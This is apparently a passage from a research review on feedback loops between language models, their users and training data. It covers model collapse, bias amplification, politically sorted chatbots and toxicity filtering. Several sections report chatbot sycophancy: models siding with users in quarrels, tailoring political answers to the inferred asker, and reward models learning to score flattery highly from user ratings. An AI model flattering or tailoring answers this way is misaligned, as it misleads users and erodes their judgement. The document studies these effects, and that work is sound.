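In another test, half the pictures showed dogs, and the programs labelled new pictures in roughly the proportions they had learned. Ninety rounds of feedback raised the share of dogs by less than 1 percentage point. This agrees with the theory that a feedback loop stays stable when programs accurately copy the proportions in their training data.

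The researchers also tested GPT-2, which completed sentences from a collection of web text. The model wrote four fifths of the new examples in each round. When it chose words at random from the most likely ones, 14.5 percent of its texts were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it instead searched for the most probable sequence of words, the toxic share fell by about 3 points to 11.5 percent. The human text was 23 percent toxic, so the model's output was less toxic than its data from the start.

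The search method had a different problem. The average number of quotation marks in its texts rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory predicted. With random choice, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

Chatbots also usually choose words at random, but this preserves the proportions in a corpus only if the model's probabilities match them. Post-training can change those probabilities, so a loop of post-trained chatbots could be less stable than the GPT-2 loop.

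### When a group disappears from the pictures

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, removed human data almost entirely. They trained a series of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before. They also trained a series of classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories), each on the latest generator's pictures and labels from the previous classifier. In an experiment with celebrity faces, the minority group disappeared and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 15 percent. In another with house numbers, all the generated digits eventually resembled a 3.

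Some groups were disadvantaged even when the original dataset was balanced. Wyllie and colleagues describe their design as a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. This corresponds to a synthetic share of 100 percent in the formula, where nothing limits the drift.

In another test, on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, the researchers made half of the generators' training data real, and the decline slowed. The real half also changed each round, because they assumed that groups the classifiers served badly would leave and stop contributing data. Human data can therefore slow the decline even as it becomes less representative, at least for images. The study did not include a language model.

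### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina and colleagues tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own text strengthens the gender stereotypes in that text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds.

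The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In the "seeded" version, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and completed it, so a little over half of the resulting text was synthetic. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones as examples. The researchers also compared continuing to train the same model from round to round with restarting from an earlier model each time and changing only the synthetic text.

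They used several measures of bias:

- **Recognition gap.** The model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each. The researchers compared how often it was right about men and about women in the same profession, squared the differences and averaged them.
- **CrowS-Pairs.** This benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which is more stereotyped. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely.
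- **SoFA.** This measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement varies with the gender of the person it describes.

Higher scores mean more bias on all three. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing gets about 25 percent right.

| Training | Recognition gap | CrowS-Pairs | SoFA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only, before the loop | 13.2 | 57.8 | 0.51 | 42.1 |
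| Five rounds, same model, seeded | 19.4 | 55.6 | 1.02 | 32.1 |
| Five rounds, same model, few-shot | 13.5 | 58.8 | 0.71 | 24.6 |
| Five rounds, restarted, seeded | 17.9 | 56.3 | 0.66 | 39.1 |
| Five rounds, restarted, few-shot | 18.9 | 61.6 | 0.73 | 37.3 |

The measures gave different results. SoFA rose in all four versions and the recognition gap rose clearly in three, but CrowS-Pairs rose in two and fell in two. In the seeded version with the same model, the recognition gap and SoFA rose the most, while CrowS-Pairs ended below its starting point, so a researcher using only CrowS-Pairs would have concluded that the loop slightly reduced bias.

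Where the recognition gap grew, it generally followed existing stereotypes. The model already recognised female nurses better than male ones and male professors better than female ones, and both gaps widened.

Proskurina and colleagues call this fairness collapse, and argue that it begins before a model's general abilities decline. The first-round results support this. In all four versions, the recognition gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points, while the knowledge score fell by less than 2 points or not at all. They also point out that the model became better at predicting its training text as the bias grew, but by then an earlier version of the model had written most of that text, which made it easier to predict.

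The few-shot version with the same model shows how a general decline in performance can hide bias. Its recognition gap reached 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level. By the fifth round, the model's knowledge score was no better than guessing, and it recognised professions less accurately. When a model makes more mistakes about everyone, the gap between men and women can shrink even if its stereotypes are no weaker.

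It is less clear that the bias built up from round to round. In the restarted seeded version, the gap was 17.5 after the first round and 17.9 after the fifth, with a dip to 14.2 in between, so nearly all the increase came from the first batch of synthetic text. In the seeded version that kept the same model, the gap rose from 15.8 to 19.4 over the same period. Continued training of one model may therefore have contributed as much as the worsening text did. Swings of 4 points between rounds also make small differences hard to interpret.

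The experiment has little in common with how companies train large models. Qwen2.5-0.5B is tiny, biographies are only one kind of writing, and the researchers discarded each batch of synthetic text after using it. They also did not mix in complete human-written biographies during the loop, although adding human text is the main remedy for model collapse.

The model also learned only from its own output, while the web contains text by many different models. Dolezal and colleagues leave open whether models degrade in the same way when they learn from one another. If one model exaggerated a stereotype and another weakened it, their errors would partly cancel out in the next corpus. But all four models in the study by van der Linden and colleagues portrayed most chefs as women, so different models can also skew a corpus in the same direction.

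## Can users' conversations and ratings narrow a model's views?

People who never publish anything online can still influence a language model by using a chatbot, because the company that runs it can keep their conversations and ratings and use them in post-training. Many developers can collect the same public web pages, but a rating goes only to the company whose chatbot the user chose. If liberals and conservatives choose different chatbots, each company may train its models on data from a politically one-sided group of users.

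### How a conversation becomes training data

The simplest signal from users is the thumbs-up button. Developers can train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers users will like, then use its predictions as ratings in post-training.

A user's next message is another signal. A reply such as "that's the wrong file" counts against the previous answer. *WildReward* (2026) describes how to extract such signals from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, 86 percent of the neutral follow-up messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, so they contained little information about its quality. Some of the negative messages were also misleading, because users were complaining about correct refusals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training on users' comments and their long-term conversation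 histories, and predicts larger gains if a chatbot in public use keeps learning this way.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a commercial chatbot, reports problems with training on users' ratings. People usually gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score flattery highly. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so the reward model favoured long answers instead. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped optimising the chatbot directly for predicted ratings and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

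Companies disclose little about how they use such signals, so outside researchers have mostly studied parts of the loop separately.

### People can learn a program's bias

A bias can pass from a model to its users and back only if using the model changes people's own judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

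In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labelled 65 percent of new sets as sad.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Participants were right only 63 percent of the time, so the program had little to learn except their slight preference for "sad". It did not exaggerate the bias when the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same slight preference, but it labelled every set as sad when they used random labels with that preference.

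New participants first did the task alone, then judged 300 more sets of faces, seeing the program's answer after each of their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time alone, compared with an average of 56.3 percent with the program and 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks with it. These figures count only answers given before participants saw the program's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. Another group saw other people's answers instead and hardly changed their own.

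The program was also more biased than the people it replaced, so that contrast alone does not show that people trust machines more than other people. Glickman and Sharot mislabelled the source of the answers to separate the two explanations. Participants' share of "sad" answers in the last block reached 55.3 percent when they believed that the program's answers came from a person, and 54.6 percent when they believed that human answers came from a program. Both the size of the bias and the belief that it came from AI therefore contributed to the contrast.

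In a second task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were going right. One program overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average. After 30 rounds with it, participants' average overestimate had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they had absorbed about 8 percent of its bias. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two programs influenced participants equally, though participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

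The experiment most directly about stereotypes used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers requested portraits of financial managers, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants repeatedly looked at six faces (white, Asian and Black, with one man and one woman of each) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this before and after seeing the generated portraits, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

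Participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts. The researchers also never retrained a program on the judgements of people it had influenced, so they did not show that the bias keeps growing from round to round.

### Flattering answers get better ratings

A chatbot can also strengthen a belief that the user already holds by agreeing with it. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong,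 but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than people who used the critical one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The study had no neutral chatbot because participants often read neutral answers as approval, so these differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism.

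The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and in this respect they resembled Nguyen's epistemic bubble. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75 percent of those given critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those given flattering ones.

Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to return to the chatbot, even though these answers made them less willing to admit fault. Training on such ratings would reward flattery, and Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to ChatGPT within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback, according to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

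Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, not beliefs about groups. A chatbot that sides with a user against her sister may not agree that immigrants are lazy, because developers often train models to avoid prejudiced statements. It seems more likely to agree with a milder generalisation, such as the claim that older colleagues can't learn new software.

### Two opposite dangers

Models that learn from their users could narrow people's views in two ways. If everyone uses the same model, its answers could draw people towards the same opinions, and unusual views could disappear. If each political group uses its own model, or gets different answers from a shared one, the groups could move further apart. Both could happen in the same society, where people might share stereotypes about nurses but hold opposing ones about political parties.

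### One model for everyone

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a shared language model could make a whole population permanently confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, one chatbot serves a group of people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly takes measurements with random errors, then tells the chatbot what she believes and how sure she is. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice and report their inflated confidence back to the chatbot.

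Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the chatbot's. One unit of confidence reported by one person adds λ₁ to the chatbot's confidence, and the chatbot then adds λ₁λ₂ to the confidence of each of the N − 1 people. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and people become certain of a wrong answer. If the product is 1 or less, they eventually find the right one. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1.

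For a chatbot with a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. But this assumes that the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would occur only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. The result also assumes that people never notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking can move beliefs back towards the truth.

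They also ran simulations on four subjects debated on Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with different opinions. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four subjects converged near one extreme. The simulations are weak evidence about real people, who do not all share one underlying model. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and did not introduce new facts that could correct the authority.

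### What people wrote to ChatGPT after new releases

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree, and they focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

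If a feedback loop is narrowing people's ideas, diversity should decline over time, and the decline should steepen when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one. Evidence for the first prediction was mixed, as diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Evidence for the second was stronger. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data, although one of these results depended on how the researchers measured diversity.

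New versions could have changed the messages for other reasons. A model that is better at programming may attract programmers, and people may move some tasks from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. To account for changes in who was writing, Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 percent of users over time. Diversity among these users declined after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure. With only three dates, the version changes could also have coincided with something unrelated, such as the end of a school term. The researchers describe the evidence as early and say they do not know why diversity fell.

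More fundamentally, the study measured which subjects people raised, not what they believed. If half the users argued for abortion rights and half against, their messages could contain much the same concepts and score low on diversity. A fall in this measure may mean that people used ChatGPT for fewer kinds of conversation while disagreeing as much as before.

### Do models' errors reach human forecasters?

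Forecasts make influence easier to study, because researchers can compare people's and models' predictions with what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so a second model usually did little to correct the first.

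Spiro's description of the three models as "a single oracle with noise" probably overstates how much bias they share. If two independent forecasters both correctly give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, each will be wrong by 50 points, in the same direction, on every toss. Their errors will have a correlation of 1 although neither forecaster is biased. Some of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors must likewise come from outcomes that were unpredictable.

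Spiro tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards the truth, and after Spiro adjusted for this, no statistically significant influence remained.

This result does not rule out an influence. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first forecasts made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few people would have relied on it. The models Spiro used to calculate the direction of influence did not yet exist. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than these models, so the users had little reason to defer to them.

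Before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that models later did, especially in technology, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Spiro concludes that models inherited their biases from human writing and may now confirm errors that people already make. Five subject areas are too few to establish this, but the explanation fits the evidence that models learn associations from their training text.

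A shared model can also make people more alike in a good way, by helping more of them learn the same facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 13 percent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

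### One model, different answers

A chatbot can also give different groups different answers without any retraining. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 politically divisive survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only a sentence about who was asking. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77 percent of questions. That share rose to 85–93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

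The models' answers may have shifted less for Democrats because there was little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, that the models already assumed an unidentified user wanted a liberal answer. They asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions. With no information about the user, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. When asked who was probably posing the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time.

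This fits the definition of a filter bubble better than most social media feeds do. It has all three of Pariser's features: each user is alone with the chatbot, cannot see what others are told and may not have chosen a partisan source. The main uncertainty is how often it happens, since few people state their party before asking a question, and multiple-choice answers may differ from ordinary conversation. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could infer a user's politics, but the study did not test this.

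### A different chatbot for each side

People may also choose chatbots that match their politics, as they do with newspapers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, and among conservatives, 64.2 percent chose the right-leaning one.

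Commercial chatbots differ less openly, but people apparently notice some difference. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except xAI's Grok.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen if users' choices between AI models determine whose feedback trains each one. It draws on the researchers' earlier experiment, in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose one to help them answer questions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for correct answers. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later, paid one. Participants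 returned to a model they had previously preferred 71 percent of the time.

To test whether one-sided feedback changes a model, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. Each model wrote eight answers to each question. Fifty simulated users each picked a best and a worst answer, and training made the preferred answers more likely. In each pair, one model's simulated users were 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other model's were 10 percent Democrats and 90 percent Republicans.

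The researchers then gave both copies 160 divisive questions not seen in training. Averaged over five runs, the two copies chose different answers on 40.9 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

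The effect sometimes spread to subjects missing from the training questions. When the researchers removed one subject area at a time, such as culture, identity and immigration, the Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40 percent of the questions in that area under the original prompt. For the other two models, this spread was weaker and did not always follow party lines.

### How realistic is the partisan feedback?

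The feedback was synthetic and the researchers deliberately made the split extreme, so these figures are not estimates of what is happening to commercial chatbots. If two chatbots shared a market with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 20-point gap between the parties' choices would give each chatbot an audience divided about 60 to 40.

The simulated users were also more partisan than real ones, because each always preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party. Suppose that 60 percent of real Democrats and 40 percent of real Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. In an audience that is 90 percent Democratic, 58 percent of real people would prefer A, but 90 percent of simulated users would. In an audience that is 90 percent Republican, the figures would be 42 and 10 percent. The simulation would turn a 16-point difference between the two audiences' feedback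 into an 80-point one.

The copies also disagreed less after weaker training. When the researchers went through the data once instead of twice and made adjustments a third as large, the Qwen copies disagreed on 3.1 percent of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 percent.

Two copies can disagree that much by chance. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers replaced part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population.

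| Share of feedback drawn from the general population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, both copies learned from the same population, so their disagreement on 3.8 percent of questions came only from random variation. The disagreement after weak training was no larger, so politics may explain little of it.

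The researchers ran each condition in the table only once. A test of the amount of feedback used the same model and apparently the same settings as the first row, but produced disagreement on 26.9 percent of questions instead of 31.9 percent. Differences of about 5 points may therefore be noise, but the fall from 31.9 to 3.8 percent is much too large to be noise.

### When small differences grow

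Törnberg and colleagues then simulated what happens when users' choices and chatbots' training repeatedly affect each other. Each of 5,000 simulated users prefers the politically closest of four chatbots, with some randomness. Each chatbot then moves a fraction η of the way towards its audience's average position, while a second force pulls it back towards the centre at a rate λ. If its audience stayed the same, the chatbot would settle η/(η + λ) of the way from the centre to that average. This is 83 percent with the main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, and would be 50 percent if the pull towards the centre were five times as strong.

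But the audience changes. A chatbot that starts slightly to the left attracts more left-wing users, whose feedback moves it further left, which attracts still more of them. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback among chatbots before each update, most of the separation between the chatbots disappeared. The loop therefore depends on each company learning from its own users.

The differences may grow or shrink, depending on how strongly users care about political fit and how strongly chatbots respond to feedback. The experiments are compatible with either outcome. The main simulation used a value for political fit near the top of the plausible range, so its conditions favoured the loop. Nobody has tested whether real users would notice the differences between the two trained copies and switch chatbots because of them.

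Personalisation could slow this separation by removing users' reason to switch chatbots. In a further experiment, the researchers trained single models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19 to 24 percent of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 percent. A company could therefore keep both groups on one chatbot while giving them different answers.

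### The cost of pooling

Pooling feedback from all users prevents models from diverging, but it can suppress minority views. Many training methods score each answer and assume that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training to completion then multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(0.41/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour.

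At β = 0.1, the value that Törnberg and colleagues used, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that gave both answers equally often before training would then give A 98 percent of the time. At β = 1, it would give A 60 percent of the time, matching the users. Real training may stop before it reaches this limit, but it can still turn a modest majority among users into nearly unanimous output.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that such averaging serves a typical user who may not exist. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models was followed by a rise of nearly 70 percent in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, but also warns that personalised models could create stronger filter bubbles than today's feeds, because a chatbot both selects and interprets information for its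 users. As a compromise, Gârbacea proposes adapting style and difficulty to each user while keeping facts the same for everyone.

Stereotypes are hard to place in that scheme, because a generalisation about a group often mixes a factual claim with a judgement. The political scientist Andrew Hall sees a similar dilemma in offering separate chatbots for different political views. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he says separate chatbots would stop any one company from dictating values to everyone, but asks whether people should use an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

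Balancing feedback between parties would also not correct a stereotype that both parties share. If Democrats and Republicans both prefer stories in which the nurse is a woman, their pooled ratings will favour those stories as strongly as either party's ratings would alone.

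## What can be changed, and does it work?

Researchers have tried to intervene at most stages, from the order of posts in a feed to the end of a model's training. A remedy can succeed at one stage without helping at the next. For example, if a less hostile feed makes people friendlier towards their political opponents but they keep writing the same posts, the training corpus doesn't change.

### Feeds with fewer hostile posts

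The Meta experiments changed whose posts people saw, or the order of the posts, and found no detectable effect on polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) selected posts by their content instead. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

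Hostile posts made up about 10.6 percent of the average feed, according to *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the paper. Participants had ordinary feeds for three days, and the extension then changed some participants' feeds for seven days. One group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, because the extension pushed those posts far down the feed. Another saw 23 percent more, because the extension inserted ones that matched the user's politics.

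The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Changing the feeds also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling over the week. Most participants didn't notice the change, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

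Oddly, a 23 percent increase in exposure to hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91 percent cut. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the increase should have cooled them by only about half a degree. The confidence interval includes that figure, so the true effect of the increase may be much smaller than the estimate. The final survey also came too soon to show whether either effect lasted.

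A longer trial found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 9,386 Americans either their ordinary Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five altered versions for up to six months around the same election. Taken together, the altered feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own.

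This does not conflict with the results from Facebook in 2020, since Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. But the evidence for such a small effect is weak. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and if the treatments did nothing, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey. On the other hand, the extension could not change feeds on phones, so a platform that made the same changes for everyone might have a larger effect.

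One of the five versions targeted stereotypes about the parties. It replaced some political posts with surprising ones, in which liberals took typically conservative positions or the reverse. By itself, this version had no significant effect on polarisation, and its users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Of the two versions with significant effects, one added news from reliable outlets, and the other promoted compassionate and reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage. Only one of the ten main outcomes measured beliefs about typical supporters of the other party, namely how far participants thought they supported political violence. The altered feeds, taken together, had no detectable effect on this belief. The surprising posts concerned other positions, so they could have corrected stereotypes about those positions undetected.

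### Do better feeds change what people write?

For a training corpus, the effect on what people write matters more than the effect on how they feel. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found the clearest effect on writing in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen subset of 742 users. The average toxicity of what these users wrote fell by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. They may have become more polite or seen fewer rude posts that provoked rude replies, but either change would make a corpus less toxic.

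Two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, seem to contradict this. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes both trials, each with 100,000 users. The first hid comments only after somebody reported them, which cut views of offensive comments by just 12 percent. In the second, a program scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. Neither trial found a significant change in how much offensive content people wrote.

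However, Nextdoor users had seen very little offensive content to begin with. In the second trial's comparison group, about one in 1,700 viewed posts and one in 400 viewed comments were offensive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a much lower threshold for toxicity and hid 7 percent of the content their participants would have seen. Nextdoor members also use their real names and live near the people they might insult.

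The second trial could also have missed an effect on what people write. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect changes of 0.02 standard deviations. People wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive comments each, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the smallest change the trial could reliably detect was about 0.001 comments per person. That is half the average, which is larger than the reductions on Facebook and Twitter.

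A trial on Bluesky, a network similar to X, also found no change in what people posted. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the feed ranked by engagement showed roughly 37 percent more outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. A third feed, which demoted toxic posts and very prolific users, reduced exposure to toxic content, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement feed.

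Platforms can also try to influence writers directly. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which deleting a comment and notifying its author made the author less likely to write similar ones, while silently hiding comments had no such effect. In a Twitter trial they cite, prompting people to reconsider an offensive reply led them to send fewer such replies, both immediately and later. These measures are a more promising way to change a corpus than re-ranking, but they target rudeness, and people can express stereotypes politely.

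### Removing toxic text from a corpus

Hu and colleagues made a model less hostile to outsiders by deleting hostile sentences from a small set of partisan tweets. A developer with trillions of tokens needs a program to find such sentences. For years the usual choice was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

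Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or examined Perspective API, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. In early tests by its developer, Jigsaw, it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Later studies found that it too often flags African American English, writing by and about LGBT people, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It also tends to miss hostility that readers can recognise only from background knowledge.

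A filter with these faults removes text by minority writers along with the abuse. It could even make the remaining text about a group more hostile. Suppose a corpus contains 90 harmless passages about gay people and 10 politely hostile ones. If the filter removes 30 of the harmless passages but only one of the hostile ones, the hostile share rises from 10 to 13 percent. The evidence that filters remove minority text comes from older research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, so it may not describe the filters developers use now.

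Using the same program to filter the corpus and grade the finished model hides the filter's errors. If the program rates a dialect as abusive, the dialect is removed from the corpus, and the model then gets a good score for never writing it. The scores are also unstable because Jigsaw retrained the program, sometimes without announcing it. When researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49 percent.

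### Adding toxic text on purpose

Removing all toxic text may also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo from scratch. All the models received the same 20 billion tokens of C4, a dataset of cleaned web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of toxic data ranged from 0 to 25 percent, with two models at each level.

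Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap between two directions by the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. When N directions share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the largest overlap is at least

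√((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

In a toy model with 12 patterns to learn and 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little toxic text will store toxicity close to unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage those concepts too.

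The researchers tested this with several methods of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts some of a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10 percent toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
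| Training on examples of good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on choices between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

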